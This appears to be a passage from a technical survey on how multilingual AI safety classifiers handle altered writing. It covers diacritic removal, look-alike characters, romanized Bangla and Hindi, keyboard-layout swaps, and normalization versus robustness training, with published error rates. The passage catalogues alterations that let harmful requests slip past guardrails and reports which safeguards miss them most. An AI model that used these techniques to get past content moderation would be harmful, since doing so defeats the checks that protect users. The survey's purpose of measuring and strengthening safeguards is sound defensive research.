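Developers have only partly fixed this. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) reports that multilingual evaluations, including the Open ASR Leaderboard (a public ranking of speech recognition models), still use Whisper's normalization. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) instead uses separate rules for each group of languages, and its rules for Indic scripts remove only punctuation and digits.

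Vietnamese depends on its marks more than most languages written in Latin letters. For example, "ma" means "ghost", "má" means "mother" and "mà" means "but" (*A Survey on Vietnamese Document Analysis and Recognition*, 2025). According to statistics in *On the Use of Machine Translation-Based Approaches for Vietnamese Diacritic Restoration* (2017), 95% of Vietnamese words carry marks, and 80% of those, or about three-quarters of all words, become ambiguous without them.

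Some of these collisions join a harmless word with a sensitive one. A reader commenting on *Vietnamese without diacritics* (2020), a post on the blog Language Log, points out that the common surname Vũ differs only in tone from vú, "breast". A rule that removes the marks and lowercases the text turns both into "vu". It also turns both "cô Vũ" (Ms Vũ) and "có vú" (having breasts) into "co vu", so a second word doesn't always help a classifier for sexual content distinguish them.

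In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on four classifiers that choose from a list of labels. They altered the texts of 13 test sets, including several for hate speech, in three ways. The last column gives the average macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over categories) of the best classifier, which scored 69.4 on the original texts.

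| Alteration | Texts changed | Macro-F1 of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Online slang, such as "ko" for "không" (not) | 61.7% | 68.3 |
| Typing errors | 90.2% | 66.4 |
| All diacritics removed | 98.1% | 59.9 |

Removing diacritics lowered the four classifiers' scores by between 9.5 and 15.5 points. This seems to contradict Ebing and colleagues, whose Vietnamese models did fine without tone marks. The difference is probably because those models had learned from unmarked text, while Ha and colleagues tested existing classifiers without further training. If so, most of the damage comes from the mismatch between the normalizer and the classifier, and a developer can avoid it by training the classifier on the normalizer's output. This is less certain for judging harm, which Ebing and colleagues did not test.

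Gorman and Pinter cite a study on Romanian that also fits this explanation. In it, BioMistral, a medical language model, defined Romanian terms better when they were written without diacritics, which Romanians often leave out. Vietnamese users leave them out too, especially in quick messages, so a classifier needs to handle text with and without them anyway.

Removing marks is much less harmful when writers treat them as optional. Arabic and Hebrew writers normally omit vowel marks except in religious and teaching texts. Gorman and Pinter found that Meta's LLaMA tokenizer splits an Arabic verse into 62 tokens with all its marks, but only 28 without them. Removing them probably brings the text closer to a classifier's training data. Modern Greek writers, by contrast, use accents consistently, and νόμος (law) differs from νομός (county) only in where the accent falls. The developers of GreekBERT,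 a language model for Greek, removed all accents from its training data. Gorman and Pinter suspect this is why it does poorly at analysing the forms of words.

Search features have caused similar trouble. Glints' *vietnamese for enginners* lists as a mistake the developers' decision to remove diacritics so that "cafe" and "café" would produce the same suggestions. In *Do not strip diacritics for search in Vietnamese*, a user of the forum software Discourse reports that search results displayed Vietnamese posts without their diacritics. Removing diacritics can help people find what they search for, but the program should use the stripped text only for matching and display the original.

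### The direction of folding

Most look-alike tables replace characters with Latin ones. This suits English, but in Russian it converts letters that were correct, since а, е, о, р, с and х all have Latin look-alikes. It produces words that are neither Russian nor English, such as "mocĸвa". According to translit's maintainers, normalizing Cyrillic text toward Latin brought a classifier trained on Cyrillic text close to chance. The page where they report this doesn't give the exact accuracy, but the result is plausible because such a classifier would hardly ever have seen these words.

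The remedy is to fold look-alike characters toward the script the writer is using. translit's *Confusable Detection* gives the example of "Банк pоссии" (Bank of Russia), whose second word contains Latin look-alikes. With Cyrillic as the target, the function restores the Russian spelling.

Choosing a target script for each word works better than choosing one for the whole message, which would damage mixed text. Folding a whole Russian sentence toward Cyrillic, for example, would also change the o and e in "iPhone". A program can instead leave words in a single script unchanged and fold each mixed word toward the script that most of its letters belong to. "Pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters has four Latin ones, so it becomes Latin. In a tie, the program can use the main script of the message.

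This rule leaves ordinary Russian words intact and repairs most English words that contain a few look-alike letters. It doesn't repair words written entirely in look-alikes, and it gets a word wrong if someone has replaced more than half of its letters. A deployer can send those cases to a repair model or cover them in training.

### Safeguards on native, romanized and mixed text

Invariance training preserves marks and keeps distinct words separate, but its drawbacks can be just as uneven across languages, because a classifier works best on the written forms its developers had data for.

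*IndicGuard* (2026) reports the accuracy on user requests of safeguards trained separately in English and ten South Asian languages, each in its usual script. Accuracy ranges only from 83.6% in Tamil to 86.4% in English. A deployer might conclude from this that the safeguards serve the languages about equally well.

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 2,049 Bangla test prompts in three ways: in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in Bangla script with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Since the prompts are otherwise the same, any difference in results comes from the written form. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each safeguard missed, then the share of safe prompts that it flagged.

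| Safeguard | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% / 1.0% | 60.1% / 1.0% | 51.8% / 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% / 2.3% | 35.2% / 2.4% | 60.4% / 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% / 10.6% | 32.3% / 9.9% | 62.9% / 4.7% |

Mixing languages made little difference, but writing Bangla in Latin letters roughly doubled the number of unsafe prompts that PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe ones. IndicGuard's false positive rate fell by more than half, so it would appear to have improved if only false positives were counted.

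Kabir and colleagues then trained their own small classifier, with 237 million parameters. When trained only on Bangla script, it had a macro-F1 of 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on Latin letters. When trained only on Latin letters, it scored 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script. When trained on all three forms, it scored at least 84.4 on each and missed no more than 1.0% of the unsafe prompts. So training can solve the problem, but what the classifier learned in one script hardly transferred to the other.

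Results may well be worse in practice. A model produced the romanized prompts, and its spelling is probably more regular than real users' spelling. The mixed prompts come from a program that swaps individual words, so some are ungrammatical. Most of the safe prompts are customer complaints that a program built from templates, which makes them easy to recognize. Ordinary questions about medicines or crime would probably cause more false alarms. The classifier also trained on prompts from the same six collections as the test prompts, an advantage the three existing safeguards didn't have.

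Romanized text also contains less information than the native script. Kabir and colleagues note that it loses the difference between long and short vowels, and that several Bangla consonants all become s. However a model is trained, it can recover these distinctions only from context.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared five open systems in eleven languages. They used hateful statements that contain no slurs or swear words, and harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to reject it. These cases are deliberately difficult, so the error rates are much higher than on ordinary messages. The table gives the share of harmless statements flagged, then the share of hateful ones missed, for four of the systems.

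| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0.0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The keyword list never flags romanized Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari. Judged on false positives alone, it works best for Hindi speakers, even though it gives them no protection. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard also flagged fewer harmless statements in romanized Hindi than in any other language, and missed the most hate there. PolyGuard flagged harmless statements and missed hate more often in Arabic than in English.

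A larger model did not improve detection equally across languages and scripts. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gives a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average across nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanized Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard scored about the same as the larger model in both, even though its developers list Arabic and Hindi among its training languages. A deployer therefore can't rely on a list of supported languages, particularly when users write those languages in another script.

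The test contains Hindi only in Latin letters, so it can't separate the effect of the script from that of the language. The paired Bangla prompts separate the two better. Sabadin and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which are meant to judge requests to an assistant, for a different task. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, though they did not test its products.

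### Three measures for each language

A deployer can find many of these problems before release by testing the safeguard on a sample of harmless messages in each language.

- The alteration rate is the share of messages t for which f(t) ≠ t. The deployer should convert the messages to NFC first, so that harmless changes of encoding don't count.
- The collision rate is the share of words w in the messages for which the language has a different word v with f(v) = f(w).
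- The change in false positives is the false positive rate of g on the normalized messages minus its rate on the original ones.

The collision rate extends a definition from *Dilated Convolutional Neural Networks for Lightweight Diacritics Restoration* (2022), which calls an unmarked form ambiguous if the data contain more than one marked version of it. The Hungarian "koros" has five, with meanings that include "old" and "sick". To compute the rate, the deployer runs f over a word list for the language and groups the words that produce the same output. Misspellings in the list inflate the rate, as do alternative spellings such as "huncha" and "hunchha", which a normalizer ought to merge. It is also better to weight words by how often they occur in messages than to count each dictionary entry once, because a collision between two common words does more damage than one between two rare ones.

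Suppose a deployer is considering a rule that removes all accents and tests it on 400 harmless messages in English and 400 in Vietnamese, averaging ten words each. The counts below are invented, but the first two for Vietnamese are consistent with the published figures.

| Measure | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Messages altered | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 392 of 400 (98%) |
| Words that collide | 2 of 4,000 (0.05%) | 3,040 of 4,000 (76%) |
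| Flagged before the rule | 8 (2%) | 12 (3%) |
| Flagged after the rule | 8 (2%) | 28 (7%) |
| Change in false positives | 0 points | +4 points |

If 98% of the traffic is English and 2% is Vietnamese, the overall false positive rate rises from 2.02% to 2.10%. Few people would notice that increase on a dashboard, even though Vietnamese users now get more than twice as many false alarms. The deployer could limit the rule to English messages, or train the classifier on unmarked Vietnamese and measure again.

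The increase of 4 points is itself uncertain. Suppose the rule caused 20 new flags in Vietnamese and removed 4 old ones. The net change is 16 messages, and a standard approximation for paired data gives a 95% confidence interval of

(20 − 4)/400 ± 1.96 × √(20 + 4 − (20 − 4)²/400)/400,

or about 1.6 to 6.4 points. So the rule probably does harm, but the sample can't show exactly how much.

When a test compares many languages, chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst error rates. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, samples of 100 messages per language will show an average gap of 9.2 points. With 400 messages per language, the average gap is still 4.6 points. They estimate that a test needs about 200 messages per language to reliably detect one language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800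 to detect a difference of 5 points.

The deployer also needs a sample of harmful messages in each language to measure the change in false negatives. Otherwise, a rule that makes Hindi unreadable to the classifier could pass the test by reducing false alarms. A trained defense doesn't rewrite the text, so its alteration and collision rates are zero, and the deployer only needs to compare the old and new classifiers on both samples.

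Each written form of a language needs its own row in the results. Software that identifies languages by their script would group romanized Hindi, Nepali and Bangla with English because all use Latin letters, and the English average would hide their errors. A deployer can avoid this by asking speakers of these languages to find the romanized messages in the logs and label them by hand.

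## Training a classifier to ignore changes of form

Kabir and colleagues' small Bangla classifier could barely classify Bangla written in Latin letters until its training data included some. Developers who choose training over normalization rely on this effect. They can train the classifier on altered copies of its examples, penalize it for scoring two forms of the same text differently, or search for alterations that currently cause errors and train on those. They can also feed the classifier characters or bytes instead of word pieces, so that a small change in spelling makes only a small change in the input.

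### Three losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a classifier is doing, and training adjusts the classifier's weights, θ, to make it smaller. Suppose a developer has n training messages. Message xᵢ has the label yᵢ, which is 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier g gives a message x a score g(x) between 0 and 1, and the usual loss for one message is

ℓ(g(x), y) = −ln g(x) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − g(x)) if y = 0.

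This is near 0 when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong end.

Augmentation averages this loss over altered copies. Let t₁ to tₘ be m ways of writing a message, where t₁ leaves it unchanged. The augmentation loss is

A(θ) = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(g(tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Each copy keeps the label of its original, so nobody has to label the copies. *AprielGuard* (2025), a safeguard model, was trained on copies with character noise, typing errors, digits in place of letters, reworded phrases and changed word order.

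A consistency loss compares the scores of the different forms with each other instead of with the label:

C(θ) = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ |g(tⱼ(xᵢ)) − cᵢ|.

Here cᵢ is a target score for message i, such as the average of its m scores. Because C doesn't use labels, it also works on unlabelled text. Developers who have labels can minimize A(θ) + λC(θ), where λ is the weight on consistency.

Adversarial training replaces the average over forms with the worst case. If S(x) is the set of all the rewritings of x that an attacker may use, the loss is

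W(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(g(x′), yᵢ), with the maximum over all x′ in S(xᵢ).

Training then looks for the weights that make this maximum as small as possible.

A single harmful message with three forms shows how the losses differ.

| Form | Score | Loss ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Full-width letters | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Misspelled | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The augmentation loss is the average of the losses on the three forms, 0.65. The consistency loss is 0.29, the mean distance of the three scores from their average of 0.63. The adversarial loss is 1.61, the loss on the misspelled form alone. If all three scores dropped to 0.2, the consistency loss would fall to 0 even though the classifier would miss every form, while the augmentation loss would rise to 1.61.

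The gap is wider for a classifier that scores 99 of 100 spellings of a request at 0.9 and the last one at 0.2. The augmentation loss is only 0.12, so fixing the last spelling would reduce it very little, but the adversarial loss is 1.61.

A four-word sentence can have hundreds of millions of permitted misspellings, so nobody can compute the maximum exactly, and developers search for bad cases instead. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this in rounds in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). In each round, they used an automatic search to attack the current classifier on a random part of the training data, and added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

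Their attacks insert short strings of tokens and don't respell words, but the same loop works for any set of permitted changes. Its weakness is that the search may miss a rewriting that fools the classifier.

Rewording is a milder alteration, and training on reworded copies doesn't always help. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that such copies alone had a limited effect on performance on ToxicChat, a test set of real conversations with an assistant.

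### What a consistency loss does to real safeguards

*Guarding the Meaning* trains three families of safeguards, in two sizes each, with a consistency loss and no labels. These models score an assistant's reply for safety, with higher scores meaning safer. One safeguard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

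When the target was the average score, verdicts changed less often, but partly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe. Their accuracy on a benchmark with human labels also fell slightly. The researchers then based the target on the spread of the scores. If a few rewordings scored much safer than the rest, they set the target at the 25th percentile, near the less safe majority. If a few scored much less safe, they used the 75th percentile, and if the spread was roughly even, they used the 40th.

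This worked better. The researchers measured the share of replies for which at least one rewording changed the verdict, then averaged the shares for replies first rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, this average fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. For the larger Granite Guardian, the average fell from 27.9% to 9.1%.

The improvement transferred only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six models changed their verdicts less often than before on replies first rated unsafe, but three of them did so more often on replies first rated safe. The larger Granite Guardian's rate of changed verdicts on those safe-rated replies rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

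Some of the training pairs also differ in meaning. A small language model wrote the rewordings and then judged whether they kept the meaning. When it judged sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Counting only its most confident answers raised this to about 92%, but it then missed most of the genuine matches. One pair in the paper matches "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second instruction would let authorized people in. Training a classifier to give such a pair the same score creates a collision, in which the classifier treats different meanings as the same.

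A consistency loss may also add nothing. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) tried one on a classifier that sorts requests by intent, and accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9%, a difference within noise. The paper's explanation is that the classifier's ordinary training already pulled examples with the same label together. The altered copies of the requests were made by swapping, deleting and repeating words, so they may also have been poor paraphrases.

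### Why harmless examples need altering too

Developers who worry about missing attacks may be tempted to alter only the harmful examples. Suppose a developer has 800 harmless and 200 harmful examples in ordinary writing and wants the classifier to handle full-width letters.

| Examples copied | Harmless full-width copies | Harmful full-width copies | Harmful share of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
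| Harmful only | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| Harmful, and 50 harmless | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |

In the first case, the classifier can get every full-width example right by flagging all full-width text, whatever the words mean. That shortcut is much easier to learn than the words. In the last case, full-width text is harmful exactly as often as ordinary text, so the letter style doesn't help and the classifier has to use the content. A rule of probability gives the general condition:

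odds of harm, given odd writing = overall odds of harm × P(odd writing | harmful) / P(odd writing | harmless).

Odd writing carries no information about harm only if the fraction equals 1, which means altering harmful and harmless examples at the same rate. With only a few altered harmless copies, as in the second row, odd writing is still a strong sign of harm that the classifier can use as a shortcut.

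After release, a classifier that has learned this shortcut will flag harmless messages that contain unusual writing. If 300 of every 10,000 harmless messages contain such writing, the false positive rate will rise by up to 3 percentage points. The added false positives will all affect people who type their language in another script, paste scanned text or misspell a lot.

Some existing safeguards behave as if they had learned something similar. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested 35 safeguards on Russian requests in ordinary and altered writing. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, missed 38% of the harmful requests in ordinary writing but only 16% of them after alteration. A likely explanation is that the model treats garbled text as suspicious, since garbling a text shouldn't make its meaning easier to detect. Consistent with this, its false positive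 rate rose from 7% to 24%, though that rise is less certain than the fall in misses because the two tests used partly different harmless messages.

### Characters and bytes in place of word pieces

The losses above can train any classifier, including one whose tokenizer splits a word with a small typo into unfamiliar fragments. Encoders that work on characters or bytes avoid this problem, as ByT5 does with "doctro". *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists other such designs, including CANINE, which processes Unicode code points, and notes that ByT5's developers found byte-level models better at handling noise and spelling variation. Gmail's text encoder also works on characters.

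Reading bytes instead of tokens makes the input longer. The 38-character Paris message from *TokSuite* becomes 38 bytes instead of a few tokens, and a Russian message of the same length would need nearly twice as many bytes. Charformer and the Byte Latent Transformer therefore learn to group bytes into larger blocks, and the Byte Latent Transformer matches tokenizer-based models at large scale. *Kronecker Embeddings* proposes a compromise that keeps the tokenizer but computes each token's starting vector from its bytes.

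Replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а changes a byte-level model's input only at that letter, leaving the rest of the word intact. But the two letters have no bytes in common, so the model still has to learn from examples that they look alike.

Older classifiers get a similar benefit from counting short runs of characters. "Doctor" contains the three-letter runs "doc", "oct", "cto" and "tor", and "doctro" still contains the first two. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared such classifiers with language models at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make an assistant ignore its rules. They altered the test prompts by replacing letters with digits and adding typing errors and invisible characters, and separately tested on jailbreaks from collections not used in training.

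| Classifier | F1, ordinary writing | F1, altered writing | Share of new jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words | 0.964 | 0.910 | 27% |
| Counts of character runs | 0.959 | 0.933 | 24% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.684 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.974 | 0.687 | 67% |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.927 | 98% |

DeBERTa and Gemma both split text into word pieces, and both did much worse on altered text. Gemma caught only 56% of the altered jailbreaks. DeBERTa caught 86%, but its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about four in five of the harmless prompts.

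Character runs are probably not the main reason for the difference, because counting whole words did nearly as well, even though such a classifier treats a misspelled word as a new word. Jailbreak prompts are often long, so many of their words remain unchanged. Majhi and colleagues also prepared a training set of altered prompts, which would explain part of the counting classifiers' lead if they were trained on it. Mamba-130M, a small language model, uses word pieces too, but its training definitely included altered prompts, and it scored 0.927.

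On new jailbreaks, the character counts did worst of the five. They measure which strings occur in a prompt, so an attack in new wording scores as harmless. The classifiers often made these mistakes with high confidence, so a system that sends only doubtful cases to a larger model would not have caught them. A character-level input therefore protects against respelling, but it protects against new wording only if the model using it has learned what the words mean.

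### HiveTraceGuard-Pro

Oblakov and colleagues at HiveTraceLab followed the advice about both labels when they trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which they released in September 2026, mainly for Russian. It is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". It has no input normalizer, so all its tolerance of odd writing comes from training.

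The training set has 464,092 rows, about 60% of them in Russian and 41.5% harmful. Where possible, the team paired a harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request about drugs with one about pharmacology. They then added 38,729 altered copies, which make up 8.3% of the rows and keep their original labels. The eight alterations are random capitals, inserted symbols, replaced symbols, invisible characters, digits in place of letters, Latin transliteration, typing in the wrong keyboard layout and phonetic spelling.

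The labels are well balanced for requests but less so for replies. Counting both altered copies and synthetic attacks, about 45% of the added requests are harmful, close to the 42% for all requests in the corpus. About 63% of the added replies are harmful, against 41% overall, so the model could still learn the shortcut to some extent for replies. The test alters only requests, so it can't show whether this happened.

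The false positive rate was 0.016 on clean requests and 0.139 on altered ones. The false negative rate was 0.041 on clean requests and 0.123 on altered ones. The difference in false positives is partly due to the test set. The clean rate comes from 4,234 harmless messages, but the team altered only 450 of them, and those were already harder to classify, with a false positive rate of 0.053 in ordinary writing. Altering these messages therefore made false positives between two and three times as common. Altered writing tripled the false negatives, which were measured on the same 345 harmful requests throughout.

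The results vary a great deal between alterations.

| Form of the request | False positive rate | False negative rate | Copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.016 | 0.041 | – |
| All small letters | 0.033 | 0.046 | None |
| All capitals | 0.173 | 0.070 | None |
| Random capitals | 0.193 | 0.136 | 6,163 |
| Inserted symbols | 0.084 | 0.099 | 6,474 |
| Replaced symbols | 0.127 | 0.122 | 6,299 |
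| Latin transliteration | 0.131 | 0.081 | 3,566 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 0.262 | 0.125 | 3,548 |
| Informal rewriting | 0.107 | 0.307 | None |

The model missed 30.7% of harmful requests after they were rewritten informally, a change that was not included in training. Putting requests in lowercase had almost no effect on performance, even though the altered training copies didn't include that change either, presumably because many people type that way and ordinary data contains many examples. Random capitals still caused many errors, even though the training set included 6,163 copies with them. So whether an alteration was in the training set only roughly predicts how well the classifier handles it.

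The model does well for its size compared with other safeguards. Among the fifteen compared, it had the highest F1 on clean Russian requests (0.88) and the fourth highest on altered ones (0.85). The team wrote these tests and used them to decide which versions to keep, which favours their own model. They did not test the model against an attacker who adapts to it.

They did set aside one collection and run the finished model on it once. The model missed 9.0% of its 156 Russian attempts to manipulate an assistant. It also flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies (56%), mostly in-character answers to role-play, compared with 4.3% of harmless replies in the earlier tests. These replies used normal spelling, so an unfamiliar style was probably enough to cause the false alarms.

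### The keyboard-layout result

Russians who forget to switch their keyboard from the English layout type "ghbdtn" when they mean "привет" (hello). Each key produces the Latin character printed on it, so a reader who knows both layouts can undo the swap letter by letter.

An earlier version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form, even though its training data contained keyboard swaps, because the training data and the test were made with different conversion tables. The training table turned five Russian letters, including х and б, into punctuation marks, while the test table left them in Cyrillic. "Хлеб" (bread) became "[kt," in training and "хktб" in the test.

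The team aligned the training table with the test and then rebalanced the altered examples. The miss rate fell to 12.5%, with no change in the model's size.

| Version | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release, with aligned tables | 0.061 | 0.358 |
| Released, after rebalancing | 0.125 | 0.262 |

The version just before the release missed even fewer harmful requests, but it flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Rebalancing reduced these false alarms but lost some of the improvement in catching harmful requests.

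The comparison doesn't establish that five letters caused most of the misses, because it isn't a controlled ablation, in which only one thing changes. These versions differ in their conversion tables, in how often each alteration appears and in other training data, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Oblakov and colleagues say that it shows only the direction of the effect. To isolate the effect of the tables, they would need to train two models that differ only in their tables, preferably several times each, because chance also affects the result.

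In earlier versions of the classifier, removing keyboard swaps from the training data raised the miss rate on swapped text from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other alterations did not teach the model to handle swapped text.

In this repair, the team changed the training table to match the test. The original table was more realistic, because the keys for х and б on a standard Russian keyboard produce punctuation in English mode. The released model may therefore handle real typing mistakes less well than its score suggests.

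### Missed harm against over-blocking

After the release, Oblakov and colleagues kept trying to lower both error rates on altered text. They added data in six rounds and changed the training objective once, but no round improved both rates. Repeatedly, the classifier either caught more harmful altered text and blocked more harmless altered text, or did less of both.

One round aimed at reducing false positives lowered their rate from 26.2% to 22.2% on keyboard swaps, and from 61% to 20% on OR-Bench-hard, a public set of harmless requests that sound harmful. But the miss rate on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, more than chance would explain, and the team did not adopt the change. Three other rounds added difficult harmless replies and pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, and each improved one error rate but worsened the other. Averaging the weights of several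 trained models did not help either.

The new data may be having much the same effect as moving a threshold, which produces the same kind of trade-off. If the model can read only part of an altered request, its scores for harmless and harmful requests overlap, and extra examples of one label mostly shift the point where the verdict changes. With keyboard swaps, the model hasn't learned to read the altered text well enough. The limit set by collisions doesn't apply, because each letter has its own replacement and the text loses no information.

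More varied data or a larger model might fix that. These experiments can't show which, because every version had 0.6 billion parameters.

### Do larger classifiers handle unseen changes better?

The 35-model comparison allows a first check because several developers publish the same safeguard in more than one size. The table shows what share of the same harmful Russian requests each model missed in ordinary and in altered writing.

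| Safeguard | Ordinary writing | Altered writing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | +7 points |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 9% | 18% | +9 points |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | +7 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | +19 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | +11 points |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 32% | 27% | −5 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | −5 points |

The larger Qwen3Guard models missed less in both kinds of writing, but alteration reduced their performance about as much as it reduced the smallest model's. YuFeng was the only family in which the larger model had a clearly smaller drop. Some of these models may have seen similar alterations in training, so this isn't a pure test of transfer.

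Howe and colleagues controlled the training, fine-tuning classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They found that size alone did not reliably protect the classifiers. On a spam-detection task, increasing the size more than fifty-fold made one attack more successful. After adversarial training against text added at the end of a message, larger models generalized better to a small change in the attack's position. They kept most of their protection when the text was inserted nine-tenths of the way through the message, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size was protected when the text moved to the beginning.

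In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested how the language of a user's request affects guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take against that request. They translated only the request, into five languages, and left the 1,220 actions and their labels unchanged, so any change in verdict came from the language. Across 19 guards, every significant increase in missed attacks occurred in a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, whose detection rate fell by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic. In guards with 12 billion parameters or more, the significant changes were all in false positives. Nemotron 3.5 30B's false positive rate rose by 5.0 points in Amharic, though the rate fell by about a point for two large guards in some languages.

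This is only a tendency, since some small guards also blocked more harmless actions. Rarer languages changed more verdicts. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, French changed 1.5 points more verdicts than a meaningless change of spacing did, and Amharic changed 4.4 points more. English rewordings and typing errors had a smaller effect, at most 1.4 points for any general-purpose model.

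The most stable guard in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts in every language, and even when the researchers withheld the request. It was stable because it ignored the text that changed. This works only when the action alone shows whether it is dangerous, and a safeguard that judges the request itself can't ignore that text.

Other studies test whether larger models cope better with changes that go beyond spelling. *UniGuard* (2026) trained safeguards of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on safety tasks in unfamiliar formats. The larger versions were only marginally better, which the paper attributes to the structure of the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared accuracy on public test prompts with accuracy on 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request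 as business or research. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite Guardian 5B's fell by only 6.5 points. The new prompts differ from the public ones in content as well as style, and some models may have been trained on the public prompts, but the difference between two models of similar size is still large enough to matter.

Training on the right alterations can matter more than model size. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), the language model XLM-R, trained on ordinary text, scored an F1 of 95.1 on ordinary Korean and 53.7 on altered Korean. Training on altered text raised the second score to 89.6. Small models trained this way came close to GPT-4.1, a far larger model that had seen only five examples, and sometimes beat it. Oblakov and colleagues found a similar pattern. They considered using a 32-billion-parameter model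 as a teacher for their small one, but dropped the idea because the large model raised false alarms on 82.7% of harmless requests with swapped keyboards, against 25.3% for the small one.

Developers can easily overestimate how well such training generalizes, because the alterations they can generate for a test tend to be the ones they used in training. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, was trained on altered copies of texts, with look-alike characters, digits in place of letters and missing diacritics. On a separate test it still had trouble with look-alikes and digits, and it scored only 0.41 on hateful texts with extra spaces inside words. Its developers call a test that reuses their own alterations a "partly closed loop". A deployer can avoid this by leaving some kinds of alteration out of training, as Oblakov and colleagues did with informal rewriting, then testing on those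 and reporting errors separately for harmless and harmful messages.

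## Experiments that compare normalizing with training

A developer can normalize a classifier's training examples, the new texts it classifies after training (at inference), or both. *DeBERTa-ConPara* varied the two steps separately and got the best result by leaving the training text raw and normalizing only at inference, even though the classifier then works on a different kind of text than it learned from.

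### Normalizing for training, inference or both

The classifier in this experiment distinguishes text written by a language model from text written by a person, and is not a safeguard. The researchers trained it on about 1.55 million English texts, half written by models and half by people. About a third of the texts came from *RAID* (2024), a benchmark with eleven kinds of alteration, including look-alike characters, zero-width spaces, misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases.

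They tested the detector on a part of the benchmark whose labels the organizers keep secret. This part has 672,000 rows. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), it covers eight subject areas, each with 200 documents by people and 6,800 by language models, and each document appears in 12 forms, one of them unaltered.

The normalizer replaces look-alike characters using a hand-picked list of substitutions, converts curly quotes and fractions to ASCII, strips accents, deletes every invisible format character and merges repeated spaces. The table shows what share of the machine-written texts the detector caught when it flagged 1% of the human-written ones.

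| Training text | Text at inference | All texts | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
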